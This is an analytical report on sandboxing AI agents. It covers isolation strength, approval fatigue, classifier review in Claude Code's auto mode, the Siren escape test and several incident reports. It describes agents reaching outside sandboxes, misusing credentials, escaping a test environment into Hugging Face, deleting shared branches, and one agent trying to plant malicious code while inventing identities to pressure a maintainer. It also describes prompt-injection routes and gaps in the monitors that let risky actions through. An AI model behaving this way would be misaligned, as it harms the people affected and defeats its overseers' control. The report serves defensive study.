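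*The Sandboxing Manifesto* states the second premise as "An agent is untrusted code", since an agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it has just read. With a sandbox, people have to decide whether to trust the specification instead of the agent. This is an improvement if the specification is short and someone has tested it, because an engineer can list the folders and addresses that a sandbox allows but not everything that a language model might do.

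### How strong the baseline must be

NVIDIA's argument shows that there should be a boundary, but not how strong it should be. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum, recommending that developers treat "plain Docker isolation" as "insufficient by default". They work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

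They reason that code-running agents differ from ordinary software because running code is what the agents are for. An attacker who wants to break out of a container normally has to get some code running in it first, which may be the hardest part. With a code-running agent, the operator has already allowed this, so only the container stands between hostile code and the host. Much open-source agent software nevertheless relies on standard Docker containers.

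Their tests support the advice, since models broke out of containers that had known weaknesses. Such weaknesses also arise easily, which is another reason to follow it. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that developer tools and hastily built prototypes can easily end up with excessive privileges or with Docker's own controls exposed inside the container. Marchand and colleagues also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

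Marchand and colleagues reject the assumption that Docker's default settings are enough, but they do not claim that every container fails. They planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and used little monitoring, and they warn that their results do not measure the likelihood of a breach in a well-defended system. A developer who has configured a container carefully, patched the host and added other controls could therefore follow their advice without a virtual machine.

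NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one, and it accepts Docker as a sandbox for running commands if it is hardened against escape. Two organisations can therefore agree that every agent needs a sandbox but disagree about which products count as one.

### Interests and weak points

NVIDIA sells the processors that run AI models, and in its articles it promotes its own OpenShell sandbox and NeMo Agent Toolkit. It also recommends other suppliers' software, such as Docker and Kata Containers, so a reader can follow the advice without buying anything from NVIDIA. AISI sells no comparable product but develops free software for testing agents in sandboxes. Willison publishes his own free sandbox software.

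The argument is weakest where it moves from the possibility that an attacker supplied some text to the rule that all generated code is untrusted. If an agent works offline on a spreadsheet that its user typed in herself, no attacker has supplied anything, so NVIDIA's main reason for distrust does not apply. One reply is that the model may still destroy something by mistake, but NVIDIA does not rely on it, since its sandboxing guidance leaves harm from inaccurate output to the user. A better reply is that users rarely know where all of an agent's input comes from. A spreadsheet may contain a column that someone pasted in from a website, and an exception for trusted input would depend on the user noticing it.

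NVIDIA also qualifies its rule by telling organisations to apply the controls according to their particular use and risk tolerance. Its article on PandasAI includes the advice to "sandbox where necessary". These remarks place NVIDIA closer to the proportionate view than the word "mandatory" suggests.

### The proportionate view: fit the isolation to the risk and the user

People who hold the proportionate view can accept everything NVIDIA reports about filters and injected text, but they object to applying the same control to every deployment.

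1. The risk of a deployment depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and both vary widely.
2. Restrictions have a price. An agent that cannot reach files, tools or the network does less useful work, and the loss grows as agents become more capable.
3. Some users can judge what an agent is about to do, and others cannot.
4. Isolation, supervision, model training and limits on tools each reduce part of the risk, so more of one can partly make up for less of another.

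A designer should therefore consider the threat and the user before choosing how to isolate the agent. Users who cannot supervise the agent need isolation they cannot turn off, while an expert can reasonably work with weaker isolation.

Anthropic summarises this as matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Its engineers note that typical Claude Code users understand commands and already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. For a developer who already runs strangers' code on her laptop without a sandbox, only part of the danger in an agent session is new. A fair assessment would count the risk the agent adds, for example by installing packages more often or by obeying instructions hidden in their documentation.

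Strong isolation can also justify less supervision. Anthropic supplies a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. A company could therefore use strong isolation to save its staff time, even if no rule requires it.

Users can also supervise an agent by approving its plan instead of every command. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents a plan that the user can edit and approve as a whole before the agent carries it out. Anthropic finds that users usually want to exercise judgement at this level. The user can still interrupt the work later, but she can't tell from the plan what an unfamiliar package will do when the agent installs it.

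Docker, whose software runs containers, makes a related argument about approvals in *17,600 Actions*. It says that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the value of using agents, and that people eventually tire and approve things carelessly. Docker would require explicit authorisation only for external and destructive actions, and let routine, reversible ones proceed with very few checks. For example, editing a file in a project with a full history would need less control than deleting a customer's records. Docker also warns that thousands of individually plausible actions can together depart from the task, so someone or something has to evaluate sequences of actions too.

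### A threat model before a virtual machine

In *Agent Sandboxing and Secure Code Execution*, Pan, a software engineer, gives a more technical version of the proportionate view. He describes isolation as a dial and tells teams to start with a threat model, an account of who might attack the system, how and why. He asks whether a model generates the code at runtime, whether several customers share the machines, and whether the work needs a graphics processor. The last question matters because Firecracker cannot give a guest direct access to one. His answers lead to the recommendations below.

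| Deployment | Pan's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Internal tools for trusted developers in one organisation | Docker with a strict system-call filter |
| Model-written code, one customer per system | gVisor, or Docker with a block on gaining new privileges |
| Model-written code, many customers on shared machines | Firecracker or Kata Containers |
| Financial, medical or personal data | Firecracker, an egress allowlist, and secrets kept out of environment variables |
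| Plug-ins from outside developers | WebAssembly or Firecracker |

Every row includes some isolation. Pan would omit it only when developers run their own fixed scripts offline, and he says almost no agent in production fits that description. He therefore agrees with NVIDIA about whether to use a sandbox, but he disagrees with a blanket demand for virtual machines because he regards Docker as the right tool for trusted code in a single organisation.

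Pan claims that a mismatch between isolation and risk causes most agent security incidents, but he gives no count of incidents. He thinks microVMs add little delay or memory use, and that the main difficulty is managing them at scale, which hosted services can take over. If he is right, performance is seldom a good reason to choose a weaker boundary, which weakens one common argument for proportionality. The better reason is that a stronger boundary can cut off access, as when Cowork's virtual machine shut out monitoring software and tools.

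### Where the proportionate view is vulnerable

A person who is able to oversee an agent may not actually do so. A developer who understands every command, for example, may still stop reading after the fiftieth approval prompt. Anthropic added Claude Code's sandbox partly because users had become less careful with approvals.

The theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's internal exercise creates a further difficulty, because the colleague had chosen to run the attacker's prompt, which is oversight in the ordinary sense. Anthropic concedes that only limits on the environment work in such a case. The company also advises designers to contain the agent through its environment before trying to steer the model's behaviour. Its rule about matching isolation to users is therefore mostly about how strict the boundary should be and who can grant exceptions.

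Anthropic sells the products in question and could lose developers to a competitor if a sandbox interrupts their work, so it has a commercial reason to think light isolation is adequate for its largest group of technical users. Docker also has a commercial interest, since customers who let agents act freely inside containers need container software.

Some rules fall between the baseline and proportionate views. After finding an attack on Claude Code's automatic approval mode, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recommended running unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox. He also advised operators to restrict outgoing connections, monitor the agents, and keep home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials away from them. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe choice if there is any risk of attracting an attacker.

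Rehberger's rule is proportionate in form because it depends on how people use the agent, but in practice it covers more sessions as users leave agents unwatched for longer. A developer who starts five agents and glances at each every ten minutes is a borderline case, because the developer is only nominally watching them.

### The insufficiency view: the agent's authority

One form of the insufficiency view concerns what users have authorised their agents to do.

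1. People connect agents to email, calendars, code repositories and company databases because the work is there.
2. A sandbox limits which of these services an agent can reach, but not what it does with a service it is allowed to use.
3. An agent can leak private data, delete records or send messages in the user's name through those services alone.

Someone who accepts these premises would limit the agent's authority before strengthening the sandbox around its code. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which controls what the agent may do once it gets there. CoSAI wants each permission to specify who is acting, on which resource and under what conditions. It also wants authority to narrow each time one agent passes work to another.

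Suppose an assistant runs in a microVM that can contact only the user's email provider and the company that supplies the model. An incoming message contains an injected instruction to forward a contract to a stranger and delete the original. The assistant can do both without touching the host or contacting a forbidden address, so a stronger hypervisor would not help. A token that permits drafting but not sending or deleting would prevent both actions. A rule that the user must confirm every new recipient would let the user stop the forwarding, but not the deletion.

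Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions stops this kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads private files and strangers' web pages is much safer if it can't send anything out.

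The trifecta describes only theft. An agent with no outside channel can still delete a database by following an instruction in a document. Willison himself recommends sandboxes, and the trifecta supports some of their controls. Limits on file access can remove the private data, and egress control can remove the outside channel.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Stride's *Sandboxing and execution isolation* (2026), part of a vendor's series on coding agents that uses the trifecta, treats egress control and sandboxing as separate disciplines. It uses "egress control" for controls on whether data can leave and "sandboxing" for limits on how far a compromise can reach. Under the broader definition of a sandbox, which includes network limits, some of the missing protection is a missing part of the sandbox. The authority argument still applies where the service an agent needs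 is also a route for data to leave. For example, preventing an email assistant from sending email would block this attack but also remove much of the assistant's usefulness.

The same argument applies to groups of agents. In a passage that Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Green then imagines people's personal agents in place of the isolated training runs, and email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache. That setup would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Isolating each agent from its host would not prevent this, because the instructions would travel through services the agents are allowed to use.

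### The insufficiency view: the most capable agents

The other form of the insufficiency view accepts that a perfect boundary would be valuable but doubts that standard products provide one.

1. Software isolation works only while the code that enforces it has no bug that the agent can exploit.
2. The most capable models can find and exploit such bugs, including some that nobody has published.
3. General-purpose products contain many features that the task does not need, and each one gives the agent more to attack.

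On this argument, a sandbox is most likely to fail with the agents that most need it. A company running a model with advanced hacking skills should use isolation designed to expose very little, monitor the agent, and prepare for an escape. It should not count an ordinary container or virtual machine as containment for such a model.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses this conclusion, writing "It won't work". Bruce Schneier is a well-known writer on security, but his evidence comes from Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (26 August 2026). He quotes its finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Trail of Bits is a security company that had early access to OpenAI's model GPT 5.6-Cyber through Patch the Planet, a project it runs with OpenAI to help secure open-source software. The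 company has a commercial interest in demand for security work, although its finding does not flatter OpenAI's ability to contain such models.

Trail of Bits still recommends isolation. A passage from its article, which a reader reproduced under Schneier's post, recommends starting with virtualisation built for security, such as Firecracker, then adding least privilege, logging, active monitoring, a limit on how long an agent can run, and a fresh environment for each use. A company that adopted all of this would have a stricter sandbox than NVIDIA's minimum. The baseline and insufficiency views differ over how much a sandbox can achieve, but under both, a company should have one.

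Trail of Bits asked a model with unusual hacking ability to break out, and a coding agent fixing a test normally has no such instruction. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do, not of how often an agent would try. However, an attacker could supply the instruction through injected text, and Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox just to finish a task.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) asks the title question in general terms after describing how agents at OpenAI spent months finding ways out of their environment. Green, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, says he tries not to work on AI and is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. By his account, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May but did nothing about it. If containment depends on someone responding to an alarm, a technically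 sound sandbox can still fail because nobody responds.

### The reply that the failed sandboxes were badly built

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many people took this as evidence that sandboxes cannot contain advanced AI. Several security practitioners replied that it showed only that this sandbox was poor.

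The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and agents, makes this argument in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He agrees that the models are good at hacking, but says that a poorly built sandbox is easy to escape and that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. His company would benefit if customers paid for better environments.

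In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer who writes for the learning platform Uphack, calls the incident an operational failure because OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared service connected to the internet. He compares this with web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually defeat the sandbox and therefore add further layers and monitoring. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

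This reply shows that the failure of one badly designed sandbox does not prove that sandboxes cannot work. OpenAI's environment is little evidence about a sandbox with no shared service. Horatau is also careful not to overstate the opposite case, and describes most of the results that OpenAI attributed to its models as depending on both the model and its environment. The model might have failed if it had been weaker or if the environment had been better.

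The reply is less convincing against the insufficiency view as a whole. It does not answer the authority argument, because an agent in a well-built sandbox can still misuse an email account. The Trail of Bits finding is also harder to blame on bad construction, since the model escaped even when the testers had updated the software. A defender can answer that a general-purpose virtual machine was the wrong choice, and "lurker", a commenter on Schneier's post, makes that criticism of the people who run such experiments.

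That answer could become circular. If people call a sandbox badly built whenever an agent escapes it, no escape could count as evidence against sandboxes. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what a good sandbox must have, and then see whether agents escape from sandboxes that meet the standard.

The reply also creates a problem for a simple rule. OpenAI is among the best-resourced AI companies, and Coder's chief executive says that many other sandboxes are poorly constructed too. A rule that required only "a sandbox" would therefore produce many that isolate agents in name only. The practitioners' criticism supports a rule that specifies what the sandbox must achieve, along with some way to check that it does.

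### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about facts, starting with whether supervision can substitute for a sandbox. The proportionate view depends on this being true at least sometimes, for skilled users and moderate risks. NVIDIA doubts it, partly because people get used to approving requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't settle the question, because careful users would also approve most prompts if nearly all requests were harmless. The useful measurement is how often a person or an automatic reviewer stops an action that would have caused damage.

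Whether the boundary holds is a separate question, and it depends on whether the threat is a faulty script, an ordinary attacker using injected text, or a model with advanced hacking skills that is trying to escape. A process sandbox might stop the script every time but fail to contain the model. The same evidence could therefore justify a light sandbox for one agent and a dedicated, disconnected machine for another.

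An agent may cause harm without escaping its sandbox. In one of the assessments behind NVIDIA's advice, egress control prevented the team from sending credentials out over the network, but the agent revealed them in its chat replies. NVIDIA now ranks control over who can use an agent above sandboxing. If most serious harm happens through channels the sandbox permits, a rule about kernels and hypervisors would address only a minor part of the problem. A broader rule that covers files, network and credentials could prevent most of that harm if operators can narrow those channels without making agents useless.

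Finally, a requirement has little value if nobody can check whether a product meets it. Willison complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so he cannot tell how far to trust them. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* calls a sandbox "a falsifiable claim", meaning that its maker should state what it prevents in terms specific enough for a test to prove the statement wrong. For example, a tester can check the claim "Code in the sandbox cannot read files outside the project folder" by trying to read one, but "The code runs in a secure environment" is too vague to test.

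Coder's chief executive chose the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project that began in March 2026, to compare sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. The layers are compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The limit works only if the program in the sandbox cooperates |
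| 2 | Software enforces it, and an operator could reconfigure that software |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

Another score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set each limit. The scheme then links the scores to threats. For instance, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Because few products cover every layer, the project suggests combining several and taking the best score for each layer.

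The project has scored 26 products and offers a program that tests a sandbox directly. But according to TechRadar's contributor, nearly all the scores come from reading documentation, and the project identifies those it has not verified. He also notes that the scheme does not cover what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. He adds that it checks whether logs exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

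A strength score also reflects how hard a rule is to evade more than whether it is the right rule. If the kernel enforces a policy that lets code read the developer's SSH keys, the file layer may score well even though the keys are exposed.

The contributor could not score most of OpenAI's environment from public information, because OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism and had left the file and resource limits out of its account. He estimated scores of 0 or 1 for credentials and 2 for the network, where the agents had escaped through a flaw in the only permitted proxy. Under the scheme's threshold for data theft, an auditor would have faulted OpenAI's handling of credentials but accepted that proxy.

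## Whether approval, automatic review or the model's restraint can replace a sandbox

People who hold the proportionate view think supervision can make up for weaker isolation. A person can approve each action, a second AI model can review it, or the operator can rely on the agent's own restraint. Each of these makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it could do, and each will sometimes fail. Anthropic writes of its own automatic reviewer that any probabilistic defence sometimes misses.

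### Human approval

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, which then relied on approval prompts, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue: the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with the earlier figure of 93%, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention when most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

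To measure attention more directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

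The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their employer's code might do better. But low stakes would not explain the fall during the session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval as the default in a product it sells, so the same result from an independent team would be stronger evidence.

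Many users also disable some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, although Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against using it outside isolated environments.

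A sandbox can make approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. Prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code introduced its process sandbox, a reduction that would take a session from 50 prompts to eight. If attention declines as the number of prompts grows, the user should be more alert for those eight, which also matter more because they concern access beyond the sandbox. However, the study did not test whether fewer prompts make users more alert, and about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session.

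Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can correct a task that has gone off course, but it cannot bring back data the agent has already sent. The user also has to notice the problem, which gets harder as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

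### Automatic review

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.

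The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might win approval for a bad action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may carry injected instructions. A separate check scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

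Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Risky actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Risky actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In Anthropic's incident log, for instance, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. The second stage cuts the number of benign actions blocked from 850 in 10,000 to 40, which makes the product much less annoying, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions.

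In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A sandbox can block or allow access to the code-hosting site, but unlike the classifier, it doesn't have the user's request, so it can't distinguish a branch deletion the user wanted from one they didn't.

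In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

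### How misses add up

A 17% miss rate sounds modest for one action, but a long session may contain several risky ones. Suppose there are five, and the classifier misses each with a probability of 0.17, independently of the others. It stops all five with a probability of 0.83^5, or 39%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − 0.83^5 ≈ 61%.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%, so the chance that at least one of five actions passes could be anywhere from about 39% to 83%.

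The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If the classifier misclassifies one vague sentence from the user as permission, it may allow all five actions. In another session, it may classify the user's words correctly and block all five. In the extreme case, where it always allows or blocks all five together, the chance that any action passes is only 17%, but all five pass whenever one does.

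If automatic review misses each risky attempt with an independent probability of 17%, an agent that makes three in a row has a 1 − 0.83^3, or about 43%, chance of getting at least one through before the limit of three consecutive blocks stops it. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer route after a block and not to work around it, so this calculation mainly applies to an agent that ignores the instruction.

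The 17% miss rate also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. It comes from agents that were trying to be useful, whereas an attacker can look for the kinds of action that the classifier handles worst. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use either.

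Auto mode did much worse on a harder test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Given 128 ambiguous requests for permission to manage software systems, it missed most of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never examines. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and reverse them through the project's version history, but that doesn't prevent harm if the file controls a live service and the edit takes effect at once.

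In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because even with no permission checks the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models only about once in 1,100 attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which may do better.

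### When the user gives the instruction

Approval, automatic review and the model's restraint can all fail together, as they did in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials. The colleague had unknowingly approved the theft, Claude showed almost no restraint, and a check based on the user's intent had no grounds to block it. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The prompt remained a risk afterwards because the team shared it on the company's internal Slack, which some of Anthropic's agents read. After someone pointed this out, the team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

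By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets or code to an outside address. A user who insists must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This addresses the weakness the exercise exposed, since the rule no longer depends on what the user wants. It still depends on a classifier recognising that a command sends out secrets, and in the synthetic tests the classifier missed 5.7% of such attempts. If a sandbox never held the credentials, code running inside it could not send them out, even if the classifier missed the attempt.

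### Siren and the model's restraint

An agent's restraint matters most when the sandbox has a flaw. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presents a test of whether Claude models exploit such a flaw. Anthropic published the test on 24 November 2026 and now runs it on new Claude models before release.

Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the test's design. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes of five types, from light process isolation to full virtual machines, and gave each one a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability. The flaws were easy to find because the test measures willingness to leave more than skill. Anthropic made over 1,700 scenarios from these sandboxes. In each, the agent gets a routine system administration task, and a file, a credential, an imitation of an internet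 service or something else that would help lies outside the sandbox. Some tasks can't be completed without leaving the sandbox.

The scenarios also include text that encourages the agent to look further, for example by stressing urgency or asking for a thorough search. None of this text permits the agent to leave the sandbox, and AI judges discarded scenarios that gave permission or seemed unrealistic. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weakened one, so an agent that leaves causes no real damage. Six Claude models were tested without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

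Anthropic recorded whether the agent looked at or tried to access something outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use occurred in 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, treating its task as permission to do so.

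Some news reports confused these figures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* gives 0.6 to 1.6% as the rate at which the 5.5 models left the sandbox, and iXBT's *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) makes the same mistake. The models reached outside it more than ten times as often as that. 杨 (2026) warns against this confusion in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*.

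Which figure to use depends on the harm. If the concern is that an agent will use a stolen credential, misaligned use is the closer measure. If the agent must not even see what lies outside, for instance because it includes medical records, reaching outside is already a failure. A sandbox is supposed to prevent both. In these scenarios, relying on the best models' restraint instead of a sandbox would have failed between a fifth and a third of the time.

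### Rules and reporting tools

Part of the problem was that nobody had told the agents where the boundary was. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to each model's instructions. Among other things, the rules forbid reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task or sending data to unapproved destinations. They also tell the agent to stop and report when it lacks access it needs. With these instructions, models reached outside the boundary 68 to 96% less often.

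In a separate trial, Anthropic gave the models a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic then added a second tool that shows whether another model has already reported the flaw. The table gives the results for the four most recent models.

| Added measure | Scenarios in which recent models reached outside |
|---|---|
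| None | 21 to 32% |
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | About 2% or less |
| Both reporting tools | 1.1 to 10% |

Any operator can write such rules in a few minutes, and Siren suggests that they are worth writing even where a sandbox is sound. But they worked less well on the older model, Mythos 5, which still reached outside in almost a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place. A reporting tool also helps only if someone acts on the reports, which the OpenAI team that Green describes did not do.

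When Anthropic combined the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode, misaligned use fell to 0% for five of the models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. These results are impressive for supervision without a sound boundary. But Siren tests whether helpful resources tempt the agent, and it includes no attacker who argues against the rules. 杨 also notes Anthropic's caution that these measures do not replace correct configuration and patching.

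On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each time. An attacker could make many attempts by planting text in many repositories.

### Whether the restraint carries over to real use

Anthropic says Siren's rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Most real sandboxes don't have an easy flaw with something valuable on the other side, so real rates could be much lower. They could also differ because of how the models behave when they suspect a test.

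Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older ones. The models that misused the bait least were also the most likely to mention a test. Anthropic can't say whether suspicion made them more careful or whether their training produced both tendencies. If suspicion was the cause, the same models might be less restrained in a session that looks real.

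METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about an earlier Claude model in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) argued that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of the alignment assessment, and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

The effect could run the other way. O'Rahilly has said that in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it took a situation to be real. The laboratory incidents of 2026 give this some support, because the Claude models that broke into real organisations had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes nothing is real may be less restrained. This is little reassurance to an operator, because safe behaviour then depends on what the model believes about its surroundings, and the model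 may be wrong.

Anthropic also cannot fully explain the improvement between versions. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to account for Mythos 5.2. Without a full explanation, Anthropic has to test each new model, and an operator who relies on restraint has to reconsider that decision whenever the model changes. A file restriction stays the same across models, though a more capable model may be better at getting around it.

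### Restraint on the open internet

In July 2026, AISI found that agents with an open internet connection and no instruction about how to use it had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on two simulated networks, with seven models. The actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most that the models could do.

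Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But no technical control kept the agents from reaching the public, so safety depended almost entirely on the agents' own restraint. Nobody had told them not to use the internet for anything beyond their task or not to deceive people. AISI says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

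The exercise was also unusual in ways that probably encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it warns against inferring a general rate from a few events under special conditions.

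Human review worked in this case, but the maintainer was considering a stranger's contribution to a familiar project, which calls for much closer attention than one of dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon. AISI's own supervision was slower. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until the morning of 28 July, when it detected traffic through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

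### Where supervision can stand alone

Supervision adds most to a sandbox when the sandbox's rules cannot determine whether an action should be allowed. For example, a rule that permits connections to a code-hosting site does not separate the deletions a user wants from those they don't, but a reviewer can compare each deletion with the user's request. Supervision can also detect escape attempts and failures in the sandbox itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a related review of past test records, Anthropic found that models had made use of misconfigurations in several sandboxes, but had not compromised any outside systems by doing so.

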